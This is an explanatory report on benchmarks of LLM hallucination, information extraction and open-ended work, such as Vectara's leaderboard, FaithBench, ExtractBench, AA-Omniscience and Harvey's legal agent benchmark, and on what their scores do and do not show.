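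Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every doubtful stretch of text and sorted each into one of three categories. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the passage or add something neither in it nor true. "Benign" ones are additions that a reader would accept because world knowledge or logic supports them, like the true detail about the Leeds retailer. "Questionable" ones are those on which reasonable people could disagree.

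Human annotators also found it hard to identify hallucinations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was as low as 0 in parts of the first round, when they worked alone. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for distinguishing unwanted hallucinations from clean summaries, and 0.68 when benign additions were a third category. Some of the apparent detector error is therefore disagreement about what counts as a hallucination.

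Bao and colleagues then ran the detectors on the same summaries and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of acceptable ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. HHEM-2.1, the version behind the old leaderboard, scored 55.3%. The best detector, at 62.3%, was RAGAS, which splits a summary into separate claims and has GPT-4o check them. GPT-4o did worse when it judged whole summaries, scoring 56.2% or 52.2% depending on the prompt.

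These scores are so low partly because the researchers picked difficult cases, and the detectors would do better on ordinary summaries. A more worrying result is that nine of the 13 detectors in the error analysis made more than 70% of their mistakes by passing an unwanted hallucination as clean. An automatic test will therefore probably miss a subtle error, and a published hallucination rate will leave it out.

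It is unclear how much this lowers the leaderboard's figures. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9% in March 2026. At those levels, a measured rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. This is only an indication of how large the undercount could be, because the listing doesn't include the detector's version and recall may differ on other texts.

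The leaderboard's ranking seems more reliable than its rates. On unwanted hallucinations, FaithBench's human labels put GPT-4o first, GPT-3.5 Turbo second and Llama 3.1 70B joint third, and the old leaderboard had the same three in the same order. The rest of the order was similar but not identical. That check applies to short texts, since half of FaithBench's passages were between 106 and 380 words. It doesn't show how HHEM performs on a 24,000-word document.

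FaithBench also shows how much a model's position can depend on whether harmless additions count:

| Share of difficult summaries with | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucinations | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| Unwanted or questionable ones | 53% | 53% | 61% |
| Any kind, including benign | 67% | 61% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked joint third of the ten models by the strictest definition of a harmful error, and seventh when every addition counted as an error. The worst problem in 21% of its summaries was a benign addition. A firm that wants explanations for general readers might prefer such a model. The leaderboard's prompt suits a firm that summarises contracts, which probably wouldn't prefer one because its readers need to know that everything in the summary comes from the contract.

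An LLM can also act as the detector, but then the test may change whenever the developer updates the LLM. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as judges with the same prompt template as an earlier paper. For both models, precision and recall nearly swapped places compared with that paper's figures. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models between the two experiments. The company has an obvious reason to favour its own detector, though its later paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduces an LLM judge that uses human-labelled examples.

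### Are errors in summaries harder to spot?

Part of the weak form of the popular claim is that errors are easier to find when there is a source. Errors in a summary might be harder to spot than errors in a short answer, though, because they sit among many correct statements. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Halluverse-M3*. They had an LLM insert a single error into each of a set of correct answers to questions and human-written summaries of conversations. The LLM either replaced a name, changed a relationship (such as the order of two events or what caused what) or added an invented statement. Native speakers checked the results in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

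The researchers then showed 14 models the correct and altered versions together and asked which type of error had been added. All 14 did worse on summaries than on answers in all four languages. In English the gap was between 7 and 10 percentage points. GPT-4o, the best model, identified 88.6% of the errors in answers and 80.2% of those in summaries. In summaries, it identified 90.1% of replaced names, the easiest type, and 67.6% of invented statements, the hardest.

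Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that errors in summaries are spread over longer stretches of text. This seems plausible, but their test differs from checking a real summary. It gave the models the correct version and asked them only to classify the difference, whereas someone checking a real summary has just the source and doesn't know whether there is an error. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which may have helped it to recognise them, and errors a model inserts on request may not resemble the ones it makes by accident. The result is a reason to doubt that checking a summary is easy, but it doesn't measure how hard it is.

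A firm may find the ranking of error types more useful than the gap. A reviewer, whether a person or a second model, is likely to catch a wrong name but more likely to miss a fluent sentence with no basis in the source. Checking only the names and figures in a summary would miss the errors that are hardest to detect.

### What hallucination tests leave out

A program that copied sentences from each document would score perfectly on Vectara's leaderboard, as the company acknowledges in its documentation. The leaderboard measures only whether summaries are consistent with their sources, not their overall quality, and Vectara advises against using the hallucination rate alone. Vectara also argues that any model built to copy would fail at other tasks that customers care about. That is a fair defence against deliberate cheating, but the score still doesn't show buyers whether a model that wasn't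 built to copy leaves out too much.

The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the source's length, so a summary of the 36-word supply contract clause from earlier can have at most seven words. "Customer may terminate on 90 days' notice" fits the limit and is faithful to the clause, but it is misleading because, like the earlier summary, it leaves out the fee. Most of the leaderboard's texts are much longer, so the limit leaves more room, but a model still has to choose what to leave out, and HHEM does not assess that choice.

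*Halluverse-M3* has the same gap in its definition of consistency. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat a text as a set of statements, and an output is consistent if every statement in it also appears in the reference. An output with no statements at all would pass. To test for omissions, the comparison has to run in the other direction, from the reference to the output:

coverage = needed points that appear in the summary ÷ all needed points in the source

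Coverage is recall applied to summaries: the share of the needed points that a summary states correctly. Suppose the manager needs four points from the clause: the 90 days' notice, the £12,000 fee, the date before which it applies and the exception for the supplier's breach. The seven-word summary has a hallucination rate of zero and coverage of 25%. A longer summary that addressed all four points but gave the notice period as 30 days would have coverage of 75%, because the wrong notice period doesn't count, and would fail the leaderboard's test. Which summary is more dangerous depends on what the manager is about to do, but the shorter one always scores better on hallucination rate.

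Vectara's hallucination rate also tends to favour models that write short summaries. On the old texts, Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, against 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Opus averaged 110 words per summary and Qwen 65, so for every 10,000 words of summary, Opus produced about 4.4 hallucinated summaries and Qwen 5.7. The published average lengths allow this correction, but it is rough because extra words don't necessarily contain extra information. The lengths also don't show whether the extra words covered anything the reader needed.

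Coverage scores also have a weakness, because someone must decide which points are needed. A finance director reading the clause would put the fee first, while an operations manager might care most about the notice period. A single list of points builds one reader's priorities into the score, and weighting the points only makes those priorities explicit. Emphasis is even harder to score. A summary of a safety report could leave the one serious defect to its last sentence, after three paragraphs on minor ones, and still get full marks for faithfulness and coverage.

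A firm that knows its readers can deal with this more easily than the maintainers of a public leaderboard can. It could take 50 of its own documents, ask the people who use the summaries to list what they need from each document, and count how many of those points a model's summaries contain. The readers should write their lists before they see any summaries, because a fluent summary can make the points it includes seem like the natural ones to pick. Somebody has to read all 50 documents in full, which summaries are meant to make unnecessary, but the firm needs to do this only for the sample.

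## Benchmark tests of information extraction and normalisation

A summary's coverage is hard to score because people who request one rarely write down beforehand which points it must contain. For an extraction, they have to provide such a list, which developers call a schema. It names each field, gives the type of value that belongs there and often describes the field. A schema for the supply contract might require a whole number for the notice period, a sum for the exit fee, a date, and a governing-law field that may be left empty. Because the schema specifies in advance what the reader needs, testers can count missed items as easily as wrong ones. Most systems return the filled-in fields as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values that other software can read.

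### From file to record

An extraction system reads the file, locates the relevant passages, fills the fields, converts the values to a standard form and validates the result. Each step depends on the ones before it, so extraction fails if the file doesn't reach the model, however good the model is.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models in *ExtractBench* on 35 PDFs, for which annotators had spent 68 hours preparing the correct answers. Two Claude models scored zero on all ten credit agreements because Anthropic's interface had a 100-page limit on PDFs. The other four models extracted 81% to 87% of the fields correctly from the same agreements.

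Missing source documents can be harder to notice than a rejected file. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at University Medicine Essen, a German hospital, that turns scans into text and discards any whose text falls below a quality threshold. It discarded 10.3% of the median patient's documents, and 52% in the worst case. If a discarded scan held the only record of a treatment, the model would leave that field blank, as it should for a patient who never had the treatment.

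Finding the right passage is hard when a file contains several plausible ones. The median patient at Essen had 52 documents, and the file date matched the date in the text for at most 59% of documents. A system that relied on file dates to find a patient's latest scan would often choose the wrong one.

When a model fills in a field, one wrong digit can make the value wrong. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, describe a model that extracted "25 to 35" from a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35. Models also tend to stop early on long lists. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench* (there is another benchmark with this name), ran 14 systems on 370 business documents. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that had to answer in a single pass scored below 10%. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run a script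 to read the table, scored 87.8%.

Conversion can then corrupt a value that the model extracted correctly, as when 1 March becomes 3 January. Validation rules catch some of these errors, for example by checking that an invoice's lines add up to its total, but a rule about format would accept "25 to 35". Stricter checks can also remove correct values. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a review of 60 extractions in which later verification stages had often blanked values that the model had extracted correctly, mostly when the evidence was spread across the document.

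### What constrained decoding guarantees

Software can force a model to keep to a schema. In constrained decoding, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests in six versions, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. It does this at each step by setting the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and scaling up the rest:

P′(*w*) = P(*w*) / total probability of the allowed tokens

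Suppose the notice period must be a whole number written in digits, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to "ninety", 40% to "90" and 10% to "30". Blocking "ninety" raises "90" to 80% and "30" to 20%. Either number produces a valid record, because both are whole numbers. Even a valid format is guaranteed only if the model finishes the record before it reaches its output limit.

A badly designed schema can force the model to produce a value that isn't in the document. The supply contract doesn't specify a governing law, so the correct answer is a blank. If the schema allows only three listed jurisdictions, the software will block that answer.

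Singh and colleagues scored format and values separately for 21 models, using Wikipedia passages, machine-read text from PDF pages and transcripts of meetings. These are the results for the model with the most accurate values on each kind of text:

| Text | Model | Valid records | Exactly correct values | Entirely correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
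| PDF pages | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

Strict marking partly explains the gap between valid and correct output. A model gets no credit for "United States" if the reference answer is "American". One example schema requires a sentence of reasoning, which no model is likely to match word for word. With partial credit for overlapping words, the same three models scored 88%, 84% and 46%. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. They work for a company that entered its own model, which came sixth overall.

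In tests of three models on the transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of exactly correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Changing the prompt is not a reliable fix either, since *LLMStructBench* (2026) reports that different prompting strategies shift errors between invalid records and wrong values.

More surprisingly, Ferguson and colleagues found that the number of valid records fell from 107 of 210 to 77 when they switched on the developers' own enforcement modes. These modes support only some kinds of schema, and all of them rejected the one for résumés, which had produced 26 valid records without enforcement. Excluding résumés, the totals are 81 and 77, so most of the fall came from that schema. Enforcement had mixed effects on accuracy, which fell from 87% to 70% for GPT-5 on credit agreements but rose from 6% to 51% for GPT-5.2 on research papers.

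Results for simpler schemas are mostly favourable. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), enforcing the full schema raised accuracy for every model on about 100 short tasks. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) likewise describes removing invalid outputs as a gain with almost no downside, though it used fairly simple formats. But *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that one large model, Hermes 4 405B, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% when its output was constrained. A firm should therefore test its own schema with and without enforcement.

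### From correct fields to correct records

Testers usually combine precision and recall into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an invoice lists ten charges, and a model returns the first five correctly and then stops. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%. Another model returns ten charges, seven of them right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 70%. The F1 scores are similar, but someone could tell that the first model missed five charges by counting the rows, and would have to compare the second model's charges with the invoice to find the three wrong ones.

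Models often have high precision but low recall on long documents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had precision and recall of about 88% on documents of up to ten pages. On documents of more than 50 pages, its precision was still 83.7%, but its recall was only 26.5%.

Accuracy per field can also make a system look better than it will seem to the people who use its records, just as a low error rate per claim can hide a high one per summary. If a record has 20 fields, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole record is right is

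0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

A third of the records would need a correction.

The results from Essen fit this arithmetic. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues used their system to fill 74 fields for each of 99 lymphoma patients, and physicians accepted 96.5% of the 7,326 results. If errors were independent and equally likely in every field, about 7.2% of patients (0.965⁷⁴), or seven of the 99, would have a record with nothing to correct. The actual number was also seven, so 92 records needed correction even though the average across all patients was only 2.6 errors. The close match is partly luck, because errors were concentrated in certain fields, with ten fields accounting for 182 of the 253 rejections.

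### Accuracy against expert answers

The tests below compare models with answers that people made or checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

**Systematic reviews** gather the studies on a question and extract the same data from each. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Two medical students prepared the reference answers, and a trainee surgeon checked them. GPT-5.2 was fully right on 85.4% of the 384 items, Gemini on 84.9%, and both on 82.0%. By the paper's own counts, at least one model was right on 339 items, or 88.3%, although its headline figure is 95.1%.

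The researchers suggest using disagreements between the two models to decide what a person should check. The models gave the same answer for 342 items, but 27 of those answers (about 8%) were only partly right. A team that checked only the disagreements would miss them.

The same GPT-5.2 did far worse in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, by Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026). They asked four models for 22 items from each of 91 papers, and GPT-5.2 matched the experts' answers on 46.5%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 56.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of item:

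| Kind of item | Examples | Exact matches, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple categories | Year, type of AI | 88.9% to 92.9% |
| Short pieces of text | Journal, country of the data | 47.0% to 63.3% |
| Judgement, or several sections of the paper | Sample size, model architecture | 2.7% to 15.5% |

Strict marking explains some of this. All four models scored zero on one item because their answers were in a different form from the reference, although full marks on it would have added only 4.5 points to the overall score. The journal's name matched only about 30% of the time, and the models are unlikely to have misread it that often. Sulaimanov and colleagues also left the models' reasoning modes off, whereas Vivekanantha and colleagues used GPT-5.2 on a high setting and had a person accept equivalent wording. Studies can therefore report accuracy figures that differ by tens of percentage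 points for the same model and general task.

Models from 2024 already showed the contrast between easy and hard items. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested them on sepsis trials. The models extracted 82% to 92% of background items, such as the study's design, without error, but only 28% to 81% of outcome figures. Over 90% of the errors were missing or incorrect values, and few were invented values. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* also reports lower accuracy for numbers than for text.

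**Clinical records** gave better results at Essen, where the system had to cite a passage for every value. It ran on Qwen 3.6 35B, an open-weight model small enough for the hospital to run on its own computers. The physicians' acceptance rate varied by type of field:

| Type of field | Accepted | Left blank by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 98.6% | 35.1% |
| Yes or no | 98.6% | 21.8% |
| Number | 98.3% | 76.1% |
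| Free text | 96.0% | 59.9% |
| Date | 84.3% | 34.0% |
| Table | 79.8% | 31.0% |

The system had the most trouble when it had to work out the order of events. Physicians accepted its date of death or last follow-up for only 55 of the 99 patients, and the rejected dates often came from the system choosing the wrong event from several candidates. The overall figure may be slightly too high because the physicians checked each value after seeing the system's answer, and it is easier to agree with an answer than to find one independently.

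Handwriting is much harder. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 prescriptions from Indian clinics. Overall F1 scores ranged from 62% to 68%, and scores for the table of medicines from 47% to 58%, though the marking was stricter for medicines. The table included a field for the active ingredient, which the models had to supply from memory because prescriptions usually give only a brand name. Wrong ingredients accounted for most of the invented medication data, which averaged 0.7 to 1.0 entries per prescription. An extraction task can therefore carry the risks of closed-book answering even if only one field depends on memory.

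Scores on **business documents** vary just as much. On invoices and receipts, Zhang and colleagues found F1 scores of 97.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 98.2% for OpenAI's Codex agent and 99.2% for Claude Code. On finance documents, which include long schedules of fund holdings, Codex scored 96.2%, but Claude Code fell to 84.7% and Gemini to 75.4%.

Ferguson and colleagues tested models on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, using a schema with 369 fields. None of the 42 attempts produced a valid record. Some more recent systems can handle large schemas, though not necessarily that one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Codex and Qwen 3.6 completed all 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields, with F1 scores of 90.3% and 87.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them and scored zero.

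Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose product came first overall with 95.6%. For many of the real documents, they accepted a value as correct if several extraction systems agreed on it, and a reviewer settled only disputed values. An error that all those systems shared would therefore count as a right answer. The 169 scanned forms were the only documents in which people checked every field.

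### Does the model leave absent fields blank?

A model that fills in every field will find most of the values that exist, but it will also invent values for fields that should be empty. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) shows this pattern in small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Their recall was 93% to 100%, but their precision was only 15% to 43% because they produced plausible values for items that the documents didn't contain.

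Somil and colleagues tested larger models on prescriptions, labelling each field as clear, hard to read or absent. A model was correct to leave an absent field blank, but leaving a hard-to-read field blank counted as a miss, because a person had managed to read it.

| Model | Absent fields left blank | Hard fields attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 91.3% | 75.8% |
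| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 80.1% |

The two models that most often attempted difficult handwriting were also the most likely to fill in fields that should have been blank. GPT-5.6 filled in about 1.4 absent fields per prescription and Claude Opus 5 about 3.9. In a pharmacy, leaving a field blank so that someone checks the prescription is usually better than a plausible guess, so GPT-5.6 would be the better choice there, even though it skipped more fields that a person could read.

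The Essen system did much better. It left 2,886 fields blank, and physicians agreed with 96.8% of those blanks. They found only one case where it had filled in a field that should have been empty. The requirement to cite a passage probably helped, since a model can't easily cite evidence for something that isn't there. Typed records are also easier to read than handwriting. But physicians accepted only 69.8% of the blank dates. Wrong blanks are also harder for a reviewer to notice than wrong values, because a value comes with a passage to check, whereas confirming a blank can mean searching the whole record.

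Correct blanks can inflate an accuracy figure. The Essen system left 76% of number fields blank, nearly always correctly, so a program that never returned a number would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The 98.3% acceptance rate for numbers is still good, but a buyer should ask for separate rates for fields with and without a value.

Zhang and colleagues give credit when a system correctly leaves a field blank, and they count an invented value against both precision and recall. Their examples show that an invented value can come from text in the document. GPT-5.4 Nano returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" from a health insurer's payment form as a patient's name. Another system copied the status of a whole claim into a status field that should have been blank. Checking only whether the words appear in the document would have missed both errors.

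### Reformatting values and choosing codes

Normalisation covers two tasks of very different difficulty. The easier is reformatting a value the model already has, such as turning "1 March 2027" into 2027-03-01. Ordinary software can do this reliably once someone has decided what the original means. Zhang and colleagues' scoring program converts eight common date formats, including the American month-first order, so it would presumably convert the supply contract's 01/03/2027 to 3 January. The same program treats "1,000" and 1000 as different values, because one is text and the other a number. A firm therefore has to specify its formats precisely, and it may be safer to have the model copy the original text and leave the conversion to software with known rules.

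Mapping a description to an entry in a large code list is harder. Hospitals do this when they assign diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), the American list, ICD-10-CM, has 74,719 codes, and they follow no pattern that would let someone work out a code without looking it up. The codes are therefore like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. A model without the list has to recall them from its training data, where many rarely appear.

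In an early test, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush and colleagues (2024) gave models the description of a medical code and asked for the code. GPT-4 performed best, but it returned the exact ICD-10-CM code only 34% of the time. The models also invented codes.

A model that is given the list of codes, or can search it, chooses between candidates instead of recalling a code from memory, but the choice is still not easy. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) cites an F1 of 0.60 on synthetic data for a system that searched for candidate codes and ranked them. It also cites accuracy of 50% to 98% for manual coding in the UK, so human coding is an inconsistent standard for judging models.

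The most recent test, *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), evaluates a system in which a smaller trained model proposes candidate codes and an LLM ranks them in only 32% of cases. The system chose the right code for 83.2% of diagnoses, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to name a code for every diagnosis without seeing any candidates. The system was therefore only about two points more accurate, but it made about two thirds fewer calls to a large model.

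These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 34%, because the newer test used parent codes, the broad categories above the detailed ones. In ICD-10-CM, for example, E11 is type 2 diabetes, E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications, and codes that begin with E11.2 are for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. If a patient has kidney disease caused by diabetes and the model chooses E11.9, the answer will count as correct on a test of parent codes. Constrained decoding could prevent invented codes by limiting the model to codes that exist, but it wouldn't catch this error, because E11.9 is a real code.

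## Benchmark tests of open-ended generation

GPT-4 was answering closed-book when it had to name a diagnosis code without seeing the code list. Closed-book questions are the easiest kind of open-ended generation to score, because each has one right answer, even though the request doesn't contain it. A legal memo or a design for a client is much harder to score, since many versions could be good. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are open-ended too, but a machine can check much of what matters about them.

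### Answers from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the first version. An AI agent wrote questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, and revised or dropped any ambiguous ones. The researchers wanted questions only an expert could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. People who ask a chatbot everyday questions should therefore see far fewer errors than models make on this test.

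The models get no documents or web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis turns the grades into three measures:

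accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 31.6% of questions that the model answered wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to 22.1% of all questions. It abstained or was only partly right on the other 9.5%. Its net score is 68.4 − 22.1 = 46.3.

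The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy, because it can rise even when a model makes no more errors than before. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If its developer teaches it the answers to the 30 questions it abstained on, it will get 80 right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 100%.

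The worked example is close to a real case. In the first weeks of version 1.1, which came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together those two numbers put its accuracy at about 59%. The rest of the comparison follows by arithmetic:

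| Approximate share of questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers only | 24% | 7% |

The bottom row is closest to what a user experiences. When Fable 5.1 gave a definite answer to one of these questions, it was wrong about one time in four. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong one time in 14, but it gave definite answers much less often. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

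The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty were below about 0.5. With the penalty of 19 from the earlier contract-date example, both models would score far below zero. A firm for which wrong answers are that harmful shouldn't rely on either model's memory for questions this hard.

### Why the two versions can't be compared

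When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero.

Models have clearly improved since then, but the rise from 4.8 to 54 does not measure how much, because the questions have changed. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others.

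Dropping easy questions lowers a model's score even if its answers stay the same. A model that gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right has an accuracy of 60%. If the company dropped 1,000 questions that every model answers correctly, that model would have 2,600 of 5,000 right, or 52%. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher, at 46 against about 43 on version 1, so no fixed correction would convert one set of scores into the other.

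Comparisons within a version are safer. On version 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% accuracy for Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, the newer model got 1.8 percentage points more right and 1.8 points more wrong, so the net score stayed the same. For closed-book questions like these, a firm that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one would have been better off with the older model.

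### Short facts and longer conversations

*SimpleQA Verified*, which Haas and colleagues at Google released in 2025, tests more general knowledge with 1,000 short questions. They selected the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, removed near-duplicates and corrected unreliable reference answers. The best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6%, but Google has replaced that model several times since.

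F1 here combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

This measure penalises guessing only lightly. The two OpenAI models compared earlier on the original SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, would have similar F1 scores of 30% and 24%. Their net scores would be −4 and −51, because o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A buyer who compares models by F1 could easily choose one that almost never declines to answer when it doesn't know.

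Real users also ask follow-up questions, and an error in the first answer can carry over into later ones. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with conversations about court cases, medical guidelines, research questions and code. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic checker looks up each source to see whether it supports the claim. In the tests reported at its launch, even the best models still hallucinated often when they could search the web. Many of the remaining errors were claims attributed to real sources that did not contain them, which are faithfulness errors like those in summaries.

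### Freelance projects and office work

Short answers are a small part of what businesses want from open-ended generation. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete work that people already pay for. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agents get real freelance projects, and their score is the share on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

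In October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Advice about open-ended work based on 2025 results is therefore badly out of date. Still, Fable 5.2's work was worse than a professional's on nearly three in five projects.

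The other 58.7% is not an error rate like those for summaries, because a project involves many decisions and can fall short through one bad mistake or because all of it looks amateurish. The score doesn't distinguish a file that needs ten more minutes of work from one that is useless. A project that passes may also contain errors, because the standard is the work of a human professional, who makes mistakes too.

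GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI assembled from 44 occupations, covers more conventional office work. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, agents complete 220 tasks with access to the web and a computer, and produce files such as documents and spreadsheets. One of three judge models then compares two agents' files for the same task, without knowing which agent made them, and picks the better set. Artificial Analysis converts these preferences into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

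In September 2026, Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1,853 on version 2 of this test, 130 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means the judges should prefer Fable 5.1's work in about 68% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5 was at 1,824, close enough to Fable 5.1 that the difference could be chance. Version 2.1 sets the scale differently, so its ratings aren't directly comparable with these.

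Elo ratings are based on comparisons between models, so they don't show whether the work is good enough to use. If two models each write a note on a supply contract and both get the exit fee wrong, the judge will still prefer one note or call a tie. Ratings can rise for years while every model makes that mistake. They are useful for choosing between models once a firm has decided to use one, but they are weak evidence of how much checking the work needs.

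Models with similar overall ratings can also have different strengths. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were almost tied overall, at 1,694 and 1,685. Fable 5.1 was ahead on the quality of its analysis (2,025 against 1,980) and behind on presentation (1,495 against 1,572). This difference matters to a firm worried about errors, because readers may trust polished work more, even when it is wrong.

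### Legal work with all-or-nothing marking

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, took a stricter approach with its Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task imitates how a partner hands work to a junior lawyer (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). The instructions average 50 words, and the agent gets a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant.

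In one task, a fictional buyer is acquiring a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 pass-or-fail criteria that cover nine legal issues the designers planted in the documents. One criterion is whether the memo notes that a particular licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

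This work is open-ended but partly grounded in the client's documents, which supply most of the facts. The agent has to decide which facts matter, how serious each risk is and what to recommend. The task therefore tests a kind of selection that hallucination rates for summaries don't measure.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the two it misses could change the economics of the deal. That argument is fair for missed risks, but some criteria concern formatting, and an agent that misses one of those also fails the whole task.

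Two organisations have run the benchmark on the same number of private tasks, 120, with different tools and judges. In November 2026, the best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 27.1% of tasks and 96.3% of individual criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations and gives no credit for a task with a material one, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. These are four of its results:

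| Model | Tasks passed | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

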